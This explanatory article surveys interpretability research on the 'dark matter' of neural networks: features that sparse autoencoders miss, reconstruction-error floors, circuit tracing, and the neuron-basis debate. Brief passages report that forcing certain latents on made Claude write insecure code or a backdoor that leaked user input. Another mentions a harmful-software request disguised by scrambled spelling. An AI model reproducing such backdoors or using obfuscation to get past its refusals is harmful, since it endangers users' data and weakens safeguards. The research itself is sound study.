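# Chris Olah's warning about the "dark matter" of neural networks

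## What Chris Olah said and the research behind it

In 2024 the AI researcher Chris Olah used the term "dark matter" for the features of a neural network that nobody has yet extracted. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers that are adjusted by training rather than written by a programmer. A feature is a concept or property that the network represents, such as the Arabic language or a security hole in a piece of code. Olah co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and helped to found mechanistic interpretability, research aimed at explaining neural networks by their internal parts and how those parts interact. By 2024 his team had a tool that extracted millions of features from a commercial language model. He warned that the tool had found only a small part of the model's features, and that researchers might never be able to extract some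 of the rest.

Olah gave the spoken version of the warning, the one that mentions safety, in episode *#452* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 11 November 2024. The episode is named after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Olah is the last of its three guests. In the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he brings up dark matter about ten minutes before the end, after Fridman asks which directions in the field excite him. Olah compares his team's main tool, the sparse autoencoder, to a telescope. Better telescopes reveal more stars, and smaller ones, but "we're only still seeing a very small fraction of the stars". He says that no instrument may ever be fine enough to show the rest, and that observing some of it may take more computing than is feasible. He thinks a lot about whether anyone will ever observe this dark matter "and what that means for safety if we can't observe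 it".

Olah did not answer his own question or give a figure for the small fraction. He went straight on to the distance between these tiny parts and the behaviour of a whole network.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns text into lists of numbers. An activation is the list that the network holds at one point while it processes a piece of text. Researchers can read every number in an activation, but they mostly can't work out what the numbers mean by examining one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which have no evident common theme.

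A better unit is a direction, which is a particular combination of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Olah's example on the Lex Fridman Podcast was an old result about word embeddings, which assign each word a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Similarly, "sushi" minus "Japan" plus "Italy" is close to "pizza". This arithmetic works only if gender, royalty and country each have their own direction, so that one can change without changing the others. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts this way in general. Olah said that everything he had seen so far was consistent with it, but that it might turn out to be wrong.

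If every feature needs a direction at right angles to all the others, a list of 500 numbers has room for only 500 features. Features such as plural, singular, noun and verb could fill that room and leave none for Italy, yet language models plainly handle Italy. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. (The podcast's transcript more than once has "superstition" here.) Two facts make this possible. First, if the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Second, most features are absent most of the time. A sentence about Japan is usually not about Italy, so the two features seldom interfere with each other. Superposition would also explain why neurons respond to unrelated things, since each neuron would help represent many unrelated features.

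### How a sparse autoencoder works

To try to separate overlapping features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. These entries are usually called latents, though Anthropic's researchers tend to call them "features". The distinction matters here because a latent may not match anything the network represents.

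The SAE of Bricken and colleagues has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a table of learned weights, adds a constant, and sets every negative result to zero. That leaves one number fᵢ for each latent, and most of them are zero. The decoder holds a fixed direction dᵢ for each latent and adds these directions up in proportion to the numbers:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, b is a constant and m is the size of the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights so as to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

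loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term penalizes density. Bricken and colleagues penalize the sum of the fᵢ; some later designs penalize the number of nonzero latents, and others keep only the k largest. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

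A toy example illustrates the two terms. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder measures how far an activation points along each direction, with all constants set to zero. For the activation (4, 3), it returns 4, 3 and 4.8. If only the largest value is kept, the decoder rebuilds the activation as 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). The reconstruction error is (1.12, −0.84), with a squared length of 1.96.

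Researchers usually report such errors as a proportion. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the total squared error over many activations divided by the activations' total squared distance from their average. If the average in this example is zero and (4, 3) is a typical activation, the fraction is 1.96 divided by 25, or about 8 per cent.

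The same dictionary could have rebuilt (4, 3) exactly, as 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), but that would have required a second active latent. If the penalty is λ per active latent, the total loss is 1.96 + λ with one latent and 2λ with two, so the sparser, less accurate version has the lower loss when λ is above 1.96. The designers of an SAE accept some reconstruction error because a description with few active parts is easier for a person to read.

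The real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons in the layer they examined, trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, and tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The SAEs learned latents for Arabic script, Hebrew script and Base64 (a way of writing data as text), though nobody had specified these categories in advance. In May 2024 Olah's team reported similar results for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One latent responded to security vulnerabilities in code, and when the researchers forced it to be active, Claude began to write insecure code. Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that for a while he had expected only to explain why superposition made the whole task intractable.

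### The written version of July 2024

Four months before the podcast came out, Olah described the idea in a short piece, "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", in *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability team. The team asks readers to treat the bulletin's contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper".

The piece starts from an SAE with 13 million latents. Claude could answer questions about small places in San Francisco for which the SAE had no latent, so Olah guessed that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. He wrote that neural networks may have exceptionally rare features, and that these may be the vast majority. Without a breakthrough, it may be "effectively impossible" to resolve features rarer than some level. He left open the large question of whether someone can find a form of dictionary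 learning (the family of methods to which SAEs belong) that is orders of magnitude more efficient. He thought this was very uncertain but not totally impossible.

A footnote explains that Olah meant "dark matter" in its original, broader sense of any matter that astronomers could not observe directly but whose influence they could see. Astronomers later came to think that it is probably a special kind of matter, unlike the matter in stars and planets. Olah chose the older meaning because he thought interpretability stood about where cosmology did in the early twentieth century. The missing features in his account could therefore be of the same kind as the ones already found, only much fainter. He also thought the comparison suggested a line of work, since astronomers learn about matter they cannot see from its effects.

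In "The Next Five Hurdles", a companion piece in the same bulletin, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, perhaps followed by the scale of large models. SAEs had since made enough progress on superposition for him to ask what else stood in the way of a mechanistic understanding of neural networks, and missing features are one of his five answers. He sounds fairly cheerful, because researchers can work on these hurdles in parallel, whereas superposition had blocked nearly everything. On the podcast he discussed two further obstacles alongside dark matter. One is "interference weights", connections that seem to link two features but are only a by-product of superposition. The other is getting from microscopic parts to the larger questions about behaviour that people care about.

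### What the remark has become in retelling

Olah's warning was about how many features researchers have yet to find, though people often retell it as a claim that researchers understand only a small fraction of what a language model computes. In the July piece he called the rare features "less important, since they're uncommon", and less than five minutes before the telescope comparison he told Fridman that even a model like Claude 3 Sonnet seemed "substantially explained, at least by linear features". Researchers could miss most of a model's features and still explain most of its computation if the missing features are rarely active.

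The retelling is partly understandable. Olah ended the podcast passage by wondering what follows "if some significant fraction of neural networks are not accessible to us", which is looser than anything in the written piece, though still conditional. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) later came very close to the paraphrase. It says that, even on short and simple prompts, its method "only captures a fraction of the total computation performed by Claude". But that sentence is about circuit tracing, a newer technique that follows the steps by which a model reaches a particular answer, and does not report what Olah said in 2024.

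Olah's own remarks are in tension. In the July piece, he ranks features by how often they occur and doesn't mention safety, but on the podcast he raises safety, where something rare can still matter a great deal.

### Three meanings of one phrase

The phrase spread quickly. The educational channel Welch Labs put it in the title of a video in December 2024, and published notes on Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024) credit the analogy to Olah and use it as he did, for features that researchers have not yet extracted. Cognitive Revolution's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a podcast interview with two people from the interpretability company Goodfire, has a chapter headed "Dark Matter in Scaling Analysis". Meanwhile, researchers had begun to use the phrase for other things, and it now has three senses.

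- **Missing features**, Olah's sense, are features that the network has but that no dictionary has extracted.
- **Reconstruction error** is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, and it is what Engels and colleagues mean when they define dark matter as "unexplained variance in activations".
- **Unexplained computation** covers the steps in producing an answer that the extracted features do not account for, as when Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write of the "dark matter" of a model's mechanisms.

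Olah co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, so even his own team uses "dark matter" in more than one sense. The paper diagrams how a model reached an answer, with extracted features as the nodes. Error nodes stand in for whatever the features leave out. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so nobody can trace where their contribution came from.

The three quantities overlap, but measuring one does not measure the others. Suppose a dictionary lacks a million features, each of which appears once in a hundred million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Together they would be active on about one token in a hundred, whereas Ameisen and colleagues find on the order of a hundred extracted features active at every token. Leaving out the million features would therefore barely change the average reconstruction error. There can also be error when no features are missing. In the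 toy case above, the dictionary held everything needed for an exact answer, and the 8 per cent error came from the penalty for using a second latent. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the model's computation had been captured. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their replacement for parts of the model could match its activations exactly on the training text and still have learned a different function, one that would go wrong on unfamiliar input.

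## The view that the missing part is a vast number of rare features

Olah's hundredfold estimate in Anthropic's July 2024 bulletin is based on a rough count of places in San Francisco. The SAE had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each of these has its own feature, the SAE missed at least a hundred features for every neighbourhood it found, and those places appear in text far less often than the neighbourhoods do.

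Olah also uses himself as an example. Claude could say who he was, but his team was a long way from extracting a "Chris Olah" feature. The same is presumably true of every minor public figure and town that Claude can discuss.

Olah's other example is memorization. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, some features work in chains, where one feature makes a certain token likely to come next and that token activates the next feature. Such a chain could reproduce a particular passage, and its features might be active nowhere else. Olah raised these "memorization features" only as a possibility, but they could be extremely numerous, since a model may have memorized far more passages than anyone would think to list as concepts.

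The weak step is the inference that a model that knows about many specific things must have a feature for each one. A model can instead represent a specific thing by combining general features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together pick out New York City. Claude might represent a coffee shop in a similar way, by combining features for coffee, a street and a few words of the name, so it would not need a hundred features to represent a hundred coffee shops.

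### What the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, the May 2024 paper in which Olah's team reported its results on Claude 3 Sonnet, has better evidence than the coffee shops. The team trained three SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Roughly 2 per cent of the latents in the smallest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share rose to roughly 35 per cent in the middle dictionary and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents, or about 12 million. Some of the dead latents may have been working latents for very rare features, since a feature that appears once in 100 million tokens would usually not appear in a sample of 10 million.

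Olah's figure of 13 million doesn't match any of the three dictionary sizes. He was probably counting the live latents in the largest dictionary, because he wrote that the SAE had "resolved" 13 million features, and the paper's count of live latents is close to that, at about 12 million.

To test coverage, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase naming a concept and took the five latents most active on the phrase's last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

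The team then asked what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones mostly did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that frequency is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

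This is good evidence that rarity explains much of what the dictionaries lack. But it doesn't settle whether the missing concepts have their own features, because the test only checks for latents in the dictionary and can't show what the network itself uses. Some of the added latents also just split an existing latent into more specific ones. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco latent, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Other latents were new, such as a group for earthquakes that appeared in both larger dictionaries and had no counterpart in the smallest.

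Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features, but they thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude too few. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing than training the model had, so the field needed far more efficient algorithms. The computing needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the amount of data must also grow in proportion to the number of features. A hundredfold increase in features would then require about ten thousand times as much computing.

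### A model of which features a dictionary finds

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) build a simple model of this picture in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They treat training as choosing how to divide N latents among the network's features. Feature i is present with frequency pᵢ, and the loss when it is present, Lᵢ(nᵢ), depends only on nᵢ, the number of latents devoted to it. The expected loss is the sum of pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ) over all features. To get this sum, they assume that each latent serves a single feature and that different features lie at right angles to each other, though they acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

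In the simplest case, each feature is either present or absent and one latent rebuilds it perfectly. A feature with no latent then costs 1 whenever it appears, and a feature with a latent costs only the sparsity penalty λ. Giving feature i a latent therefore saves pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best use of N latents is to cover the N commonest features. Suppose also that frequency falls with rank as a power law:

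pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

The combined frequency of all features beyond rank N is proportional to N^−α, so the part of the loss that more latents can remove shrinks at that rate. When α is larger, frequencies fall off faster and rare features contribute less to the total.

The following figures apply the paper's power law to Olah's estimate, but are not from the paper itself. Suppose the network has 1.3 billion features and a dictionary has found the 13 million most common, so that 99 per cent are missing. If α is 0.5, the missing features account for about 0.02 per cent of all feature occurrences. If α is 0.1, they account for about 8 per cent. With 300 features active at each token, which is roughly the upper limit that Templeton and colleagues report for latents, a missing feature would be active about once every 17 tokens in the first case, and about 23 would be active at every token in the second.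 The share of activity that the dictionary covers therefore depends on α.

Nobody knows α, but Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate it by ranking the latents of some open SAEs by how often each is active. The frequencies fell with rank at exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a slip, because the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. The missing features in the example would then account for 70 to 86 per cent of occurrences. That range is also unreliable, because the slopes come only from latents ranked between 100 and 10,000, and the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features.

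Their other approach, which they call highly speculative, borrows α from the rate at which language models improve as they grow. A published value of 0.07 would put the missing share at about 11 per cent, and another of 0.34 would put it at about 0.25 per cent. Templeton and colleagues speculated that their coverage results might reflect Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is 1/n as common as the first. That corresponds to an α of zero and a missing share of about 21 per cent. So even if there are a vast number of rare features, the account of the network's activity could be nearly complete or seriously incomplete.

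A feature's rarity also doesn't indicate how much it matters when it is active. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had a latent for backdoors in code, and when Templeton and colleagues forced it to be active, Claude wrote a program with a hidden opening that sent out the user's input. Most text has nothing to do with backdoors, so a latent like this contributes very little to any average. The loss weights each feature's reconstruction error by how often the feature appears, and doesn't measure what the feature makes the model do.

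### When extra latents do not find new features

The account so far assumes that each feature needs only one latent. A feature manifold is a feature that takes a continuous range of values in several dimensions, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can always divide it more finely. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, with each latent covering a shorter arc. This tiling, as they call it, lowers the loss without finding anything new, and latents used for a common manifold are unavailable for rare features.

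To see when tiling takes over, suppose that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β when n latents serve it. A small β means that returns diminish slowly, so the hundredth latent on a manifold is still worth something. The loss is lowest when one more latent would help every feature equally, which makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). There are two cases:

- If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, as in the simple model.
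- If β is smaller than α, the number found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the number of features per latent falls towards zero as the dictionary grows.

For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, a dictionary with a hundred times as many latents finds only about 25 times as many features.

A single manifold can produce the effect. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and every other feature needed a single latent. With α at 0.5 and β well below it, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold. If real SAEs behaved this way, a network's missing features would not have to be especially rare, and building larger dictionaries would be a poor way to find them.

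Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because it depends on α and β, and they know neither. β depends on the shape of the manifolds inside real networks. They measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem, on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the centre. But real features also vary in intensity, which corresponds to distance from the centre. When they let that distance vary, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the problem arising in practice.

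They also looked for signs of tiling in existing SAEs. Latents that tile a manifold should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. Few latents did so in SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of Google language models. In one dictionary they examined more closely, the nearest neighbour of each of these latents was dead, so the pair could not have been tiling a manifold together. In an image-recognition model, a meaningful fraction of latents had close neighbours, but these may simply have been duplicates. There is little sign so far that tiling uses up most of a dictionary for language models.

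Extra latents can also go unused, as many did in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries. *ELROND* (2026), a paper on image generators, reports that a dictionary 32 times larger had only about six times as many latents in use. But its SAEs were trained on just 50,000 examples, all for the concept "monster", and there may not have been many more directions to find.

### Attempts to reach the rare features

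If frequency decides which features a dictionary finds, one remedy is to change the frequencies. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, use "dark matter" in Olah's sense of missing features and train SAEs that specialize in one subject. They start with an ordinary SAE and a small set of example texts, search a large body of text for similar passages, and continue training the SAE on those passages. Concepts that are rare on the web as a whole are much more common there. For physics, they started with a 16,384-latent SAE for Google's Gemma 2B and used about 9,000 tokens of physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text.

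At the same sparsity, the specialized SAE disrupted the language model's predictions on physics text less than an SAE that started from the same point but was trained further on general text. Its latents also covered more of the rare words in physics papers. Experiments on toxic language gave similar results.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested SAEs on a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. It had learned only from male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Removing gender-related latents from a general SAE raised accuracy on the group it classified least accurately (female professors, for instance) from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent. With specialized SAEs, accuracy reached 88.5 per cent. Most of that advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier after the removal, with accuracy reaching 89.0 per cent for the general SAE and 89.5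 per cent for the specialized ones.

Specialized SAEs could plausibly find the coffee shops, given enough text about San Francisco. But a researcher has to choose the subject and supply the examples. Five biographies were enough for the profession task, but nobody can supply examples of a feature they don't suspect exists. Muhamed and colleagues list as a limitation that their method depends on good starting examples. They also tried a loss that gives the most weight to the examples the SAE reconstructs worst, which further improved coverage of rare words but required more computation.

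Another idea, which Anthropic proposed in its April 2024 bulletin, is to add terms to the SAE's training loss for how strongly each latent, and whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, affects the language model's output. *Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions this as a possible way to learn rare features from less data. A brief trial on a one-layer model produced latents that seemed about as good as the usual ones, but the researchers did not consider this conclusive.

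The need for data is hard to avoid. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, studied how many different activations an SAE needs if training can reuse them. With dictionaries of about 16,000 to 128,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the number roughly doubled each time the dictionary did, reaching 160 to 320 million for the largest. Once they had that many, reusing old activations worked almost as well as collecting new ones. But reuse can't add a feature that was never in the collection. If samples are independent, the probability that a feature with frequency p is absent from U activations is (1 − p)^U. For a feature that appears once in a billion tokens and a collection of 320 million, this probability is about 73 per cent. Koriagin and colleagues judged whether they had enough data mainly by reconstruction error, which very rare features hardly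 affect, so finding those features would probably take more data than their results suggest.

The openly available dictionaries of 2026 are much smaller than the one Olah was discussing. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five collections, including its own for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The widest SAEs on the list have about 256,000 latents, and the paper's own have at most 65,000, so the millions in the title must be a total across many SAEs. The list leaves out anything companies have kept private. Open projects have mostly used their computing to cover every layer of a model instead of searching one layer in depth. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses SAEs of the widest size on Google's Gemma 3 27B. These have 262,000 latents, 1/128 as many as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.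 If the rule from *Scaling Monosemanticity* carries over, even a dictionary of that size with no dead latents would tend to miss concepts that appear much less than once in 262,000 tokens.

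## The view that the missing part comes from the method

If rare features were the only thing missing, reconstruction error should keep falling towards zero as dictionaries grow. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that it levels off instead. Working at OpenAI, they trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Each SAE kept only the k largest latents at each token, and the error followed this formula:

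error = A(k) · n^−c(k) + B(k)

Here n is the number of latents. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second term, the floor, does not depend on n.

Their fitted values put the floor at about 18 per cent of the variance with 128 active latents and 20 per cent with 32, so allowing more active latents lowers it only slowly. With 128 active, a dictionary of 16 million latents leaves about 23 per cent of the variance unexplained, and one a hundred times larger would still leave about 20 per cent. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on the largest SAE's reconstructions, errors of this size made it predict text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing.

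Gao and colleagues had been unsure whether the error would have a floor. They suggested that activations may contain structure other than sparse features. The extreme case is unstructured noise, which extra latents would barely help reconstruct.

The floor applies to the dictionaries people can train, and it isn't a strict limit. Gao and colleagues themselves note that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild everything with one active latent by having a latent for every possible activation, though such a dictionary would explain nothing. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a later paper on how SAE error scales, therefore goes too far in describing the floor as "variance no dictionary can capture" at a given sparsity. It also points out that the formula came from a single layer of the model.

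### What the leftover error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error itself. They collected about 247,000 activations from Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, ran existing SAEs on them, and measured how much of the error a linear map could predict from the original activation. A linear map only multiplies the activation's numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. If an SAE has failed to learn some features, and their directions overlap little with those of other features, a linear map should be able to find them.

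The errors were surprisingly predictable. A linear map accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length, though less in the first and last few layers. Predicting the whole error vector was harder, with 15 to 72 per cent of the variance accounted for and lower values for larger dictionaries. The SAEs' reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, which could explain only part of this predictability. A map that only corrected the length would predict errors pointing in the same direction as the activation, but the predicted errors pointed in a noticeably different direction.

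The nonlinear error is the part that neither the SAE nor the linear map can account for. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude at a fixed sparsity, so larger dictionaries reduced only the linear error. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, although there were fewer SAEs to compare. Extending the middle-layer trends suggests that even a very large dictionary would leave the nonlinear error and some of the linear error.

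Engels and colleagues then tested whether the nonlinear error was made of features that the SAE had not yet learned:

- **Predicting its length.** If a vector is a sum of features at nearly right angles to each other, a linear map should predict its squared length well. This worked almost perfectly for the activations themselves and less well for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.
- **Training new SAEs on it.** They took one SAE whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each half. The one for the nonlinear half left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the linear half. Its latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable, as judged by how well a language model could use a written explanation to predict when a latent was active.

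The second test is weaker evidence than the first. An SAE that explains 41 per cent of the nonlinear error has found a lot of structure there, and a five-point gap is only a difference of degree. The results support the paper's more careful claim, that the nonlinear error contains a smaller proportion of unlearned features, better than the claim that it contains none.

The error also contains information that the model uses. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

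"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" tests two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. The first kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This cut the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents is not the main cause. The second used SAEs on earlier parts of the network to predict the error in a later part. This predicted 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 per cent of the total. Most of the nonlinear error remains unexplained, and the paper concludes that SAEs need to become "better, not just bigger".

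### How much this counts against rare features

These results are good evidence that missing features are not the whole of reconstruction error, but they are much weaker evidence about how many features are missing. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had an even chance of finding a concept that appears roughly once in 12 million tokens. A feature that rare has only about a 2 per cent chance of appearing among the 247,000 activations in this study. A network could have a billion such features, and nearly all of them would be absent from the sample.

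The rare features might still show up together if enough of them are active at each token, but it isn't clear that they would show up as linear error. The models in the study have fewer than 5,000 numbers in each activation. If a very large number of features overlap in that space, as superposition allows, the missing ones share directions with features the SAE has already found, and a linear map can't separate the two. Some of the rare features could then end up in the nonlinear error. Their contribution would also stay roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if they were too rare for any of the dictionaries to capture.

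Engels and colleagues also found that large SAEs have high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying the small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicts the large one's error well. A structural fault in the method could explain this, but so could text full of rare concepts that neither dictionary covers. The study therefore makes it unlikely that making SAEs larger will be enough to remove the error, but it does little to support or refute Olah's guess about the number of missing features.

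### The gap inside single answers

Average error gives little idea of what is lost in explaining a particular answer, which Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* shows more directly. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a relative of the SAE, called a cross-layer transcoder, which takes the input to the MLPs and predicts their output from a few active features. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model" whose steps people can try to interpret.

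The best replacement for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers made the test fairly hard by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. On average, the reconstruction missed 11.5 per cent of the MLP output, and these errors compound from layer to layer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest dictionary had 30 million features and missed 21.7 per cent.

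To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention fixed and use error nodes to add back whatever the features miss at each step. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of these error nodes. The share of an answer that the features explain varies. In one example diagram, the researchers could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features alone.

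In the worst cases, the error nodes hide what a researcher wants to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for harmful software that the user had disguised by scrambling the spelling. The diagram contained features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was unlike the text they had used to train the transcoder.

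Ameisen and colleagues attribute dark matter partly to dictionary size, because their dictionaries don't have a feature for every concept the model might know. This gives the rare-feature account some support as well. But other results in the paper suggest that larger dictionaries bring problems too. The researchers changed features in the replacement model and checked whether the effects matched those of the same change in the original model. The match was reasonable one layer later but became much worse over several layers, and it was slightly worse for larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries also had narrower features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no single feature active on all of them.

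The diagrams leave out attention for a separate reason. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the diagram showed that it answered "B" because of a feature for text that follows "(B)". The diagram doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step runs through attention. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made their diagrams "essentially useless". A perfect dictionary for the MLPs would not help with those prompts.

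### Reading the neurons directly

A more radical response is to give up the second network. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who did some of the early work on superposition with Olah, makes this case in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and should study a network's own neurons.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article on the reaction to the essay. In 2019 he and Olah also found a car detector that seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network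 storing cars in spare capacity. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second example of the right kind.

He has a similar explanation for the neurons that seemed unreadable in InceptionV1's last layer. When he retrained the model with later design improvements, leaving its size and data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Where neurons still seem to have several functions, he thinks those functions usually developed from a single one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

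For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from what he calls "preliminary audits" of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which someone could call one job or several. If he considers only strong activations, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97 per cent, though his samples are fairly small. He included an overall number mainly because early readers wanted one, and he advises against relying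 on it too heavily.

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to how it interacted with other neurons. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then described what each neuron does, and another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

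Other groups have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In an earlier comparison, Ameisen and colleagues had instead found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

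Critics question the evidence and how widely it applies. Some of their objections appear in the news article on the essay, which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings is understood. Olah does not seem to have replied publicly.

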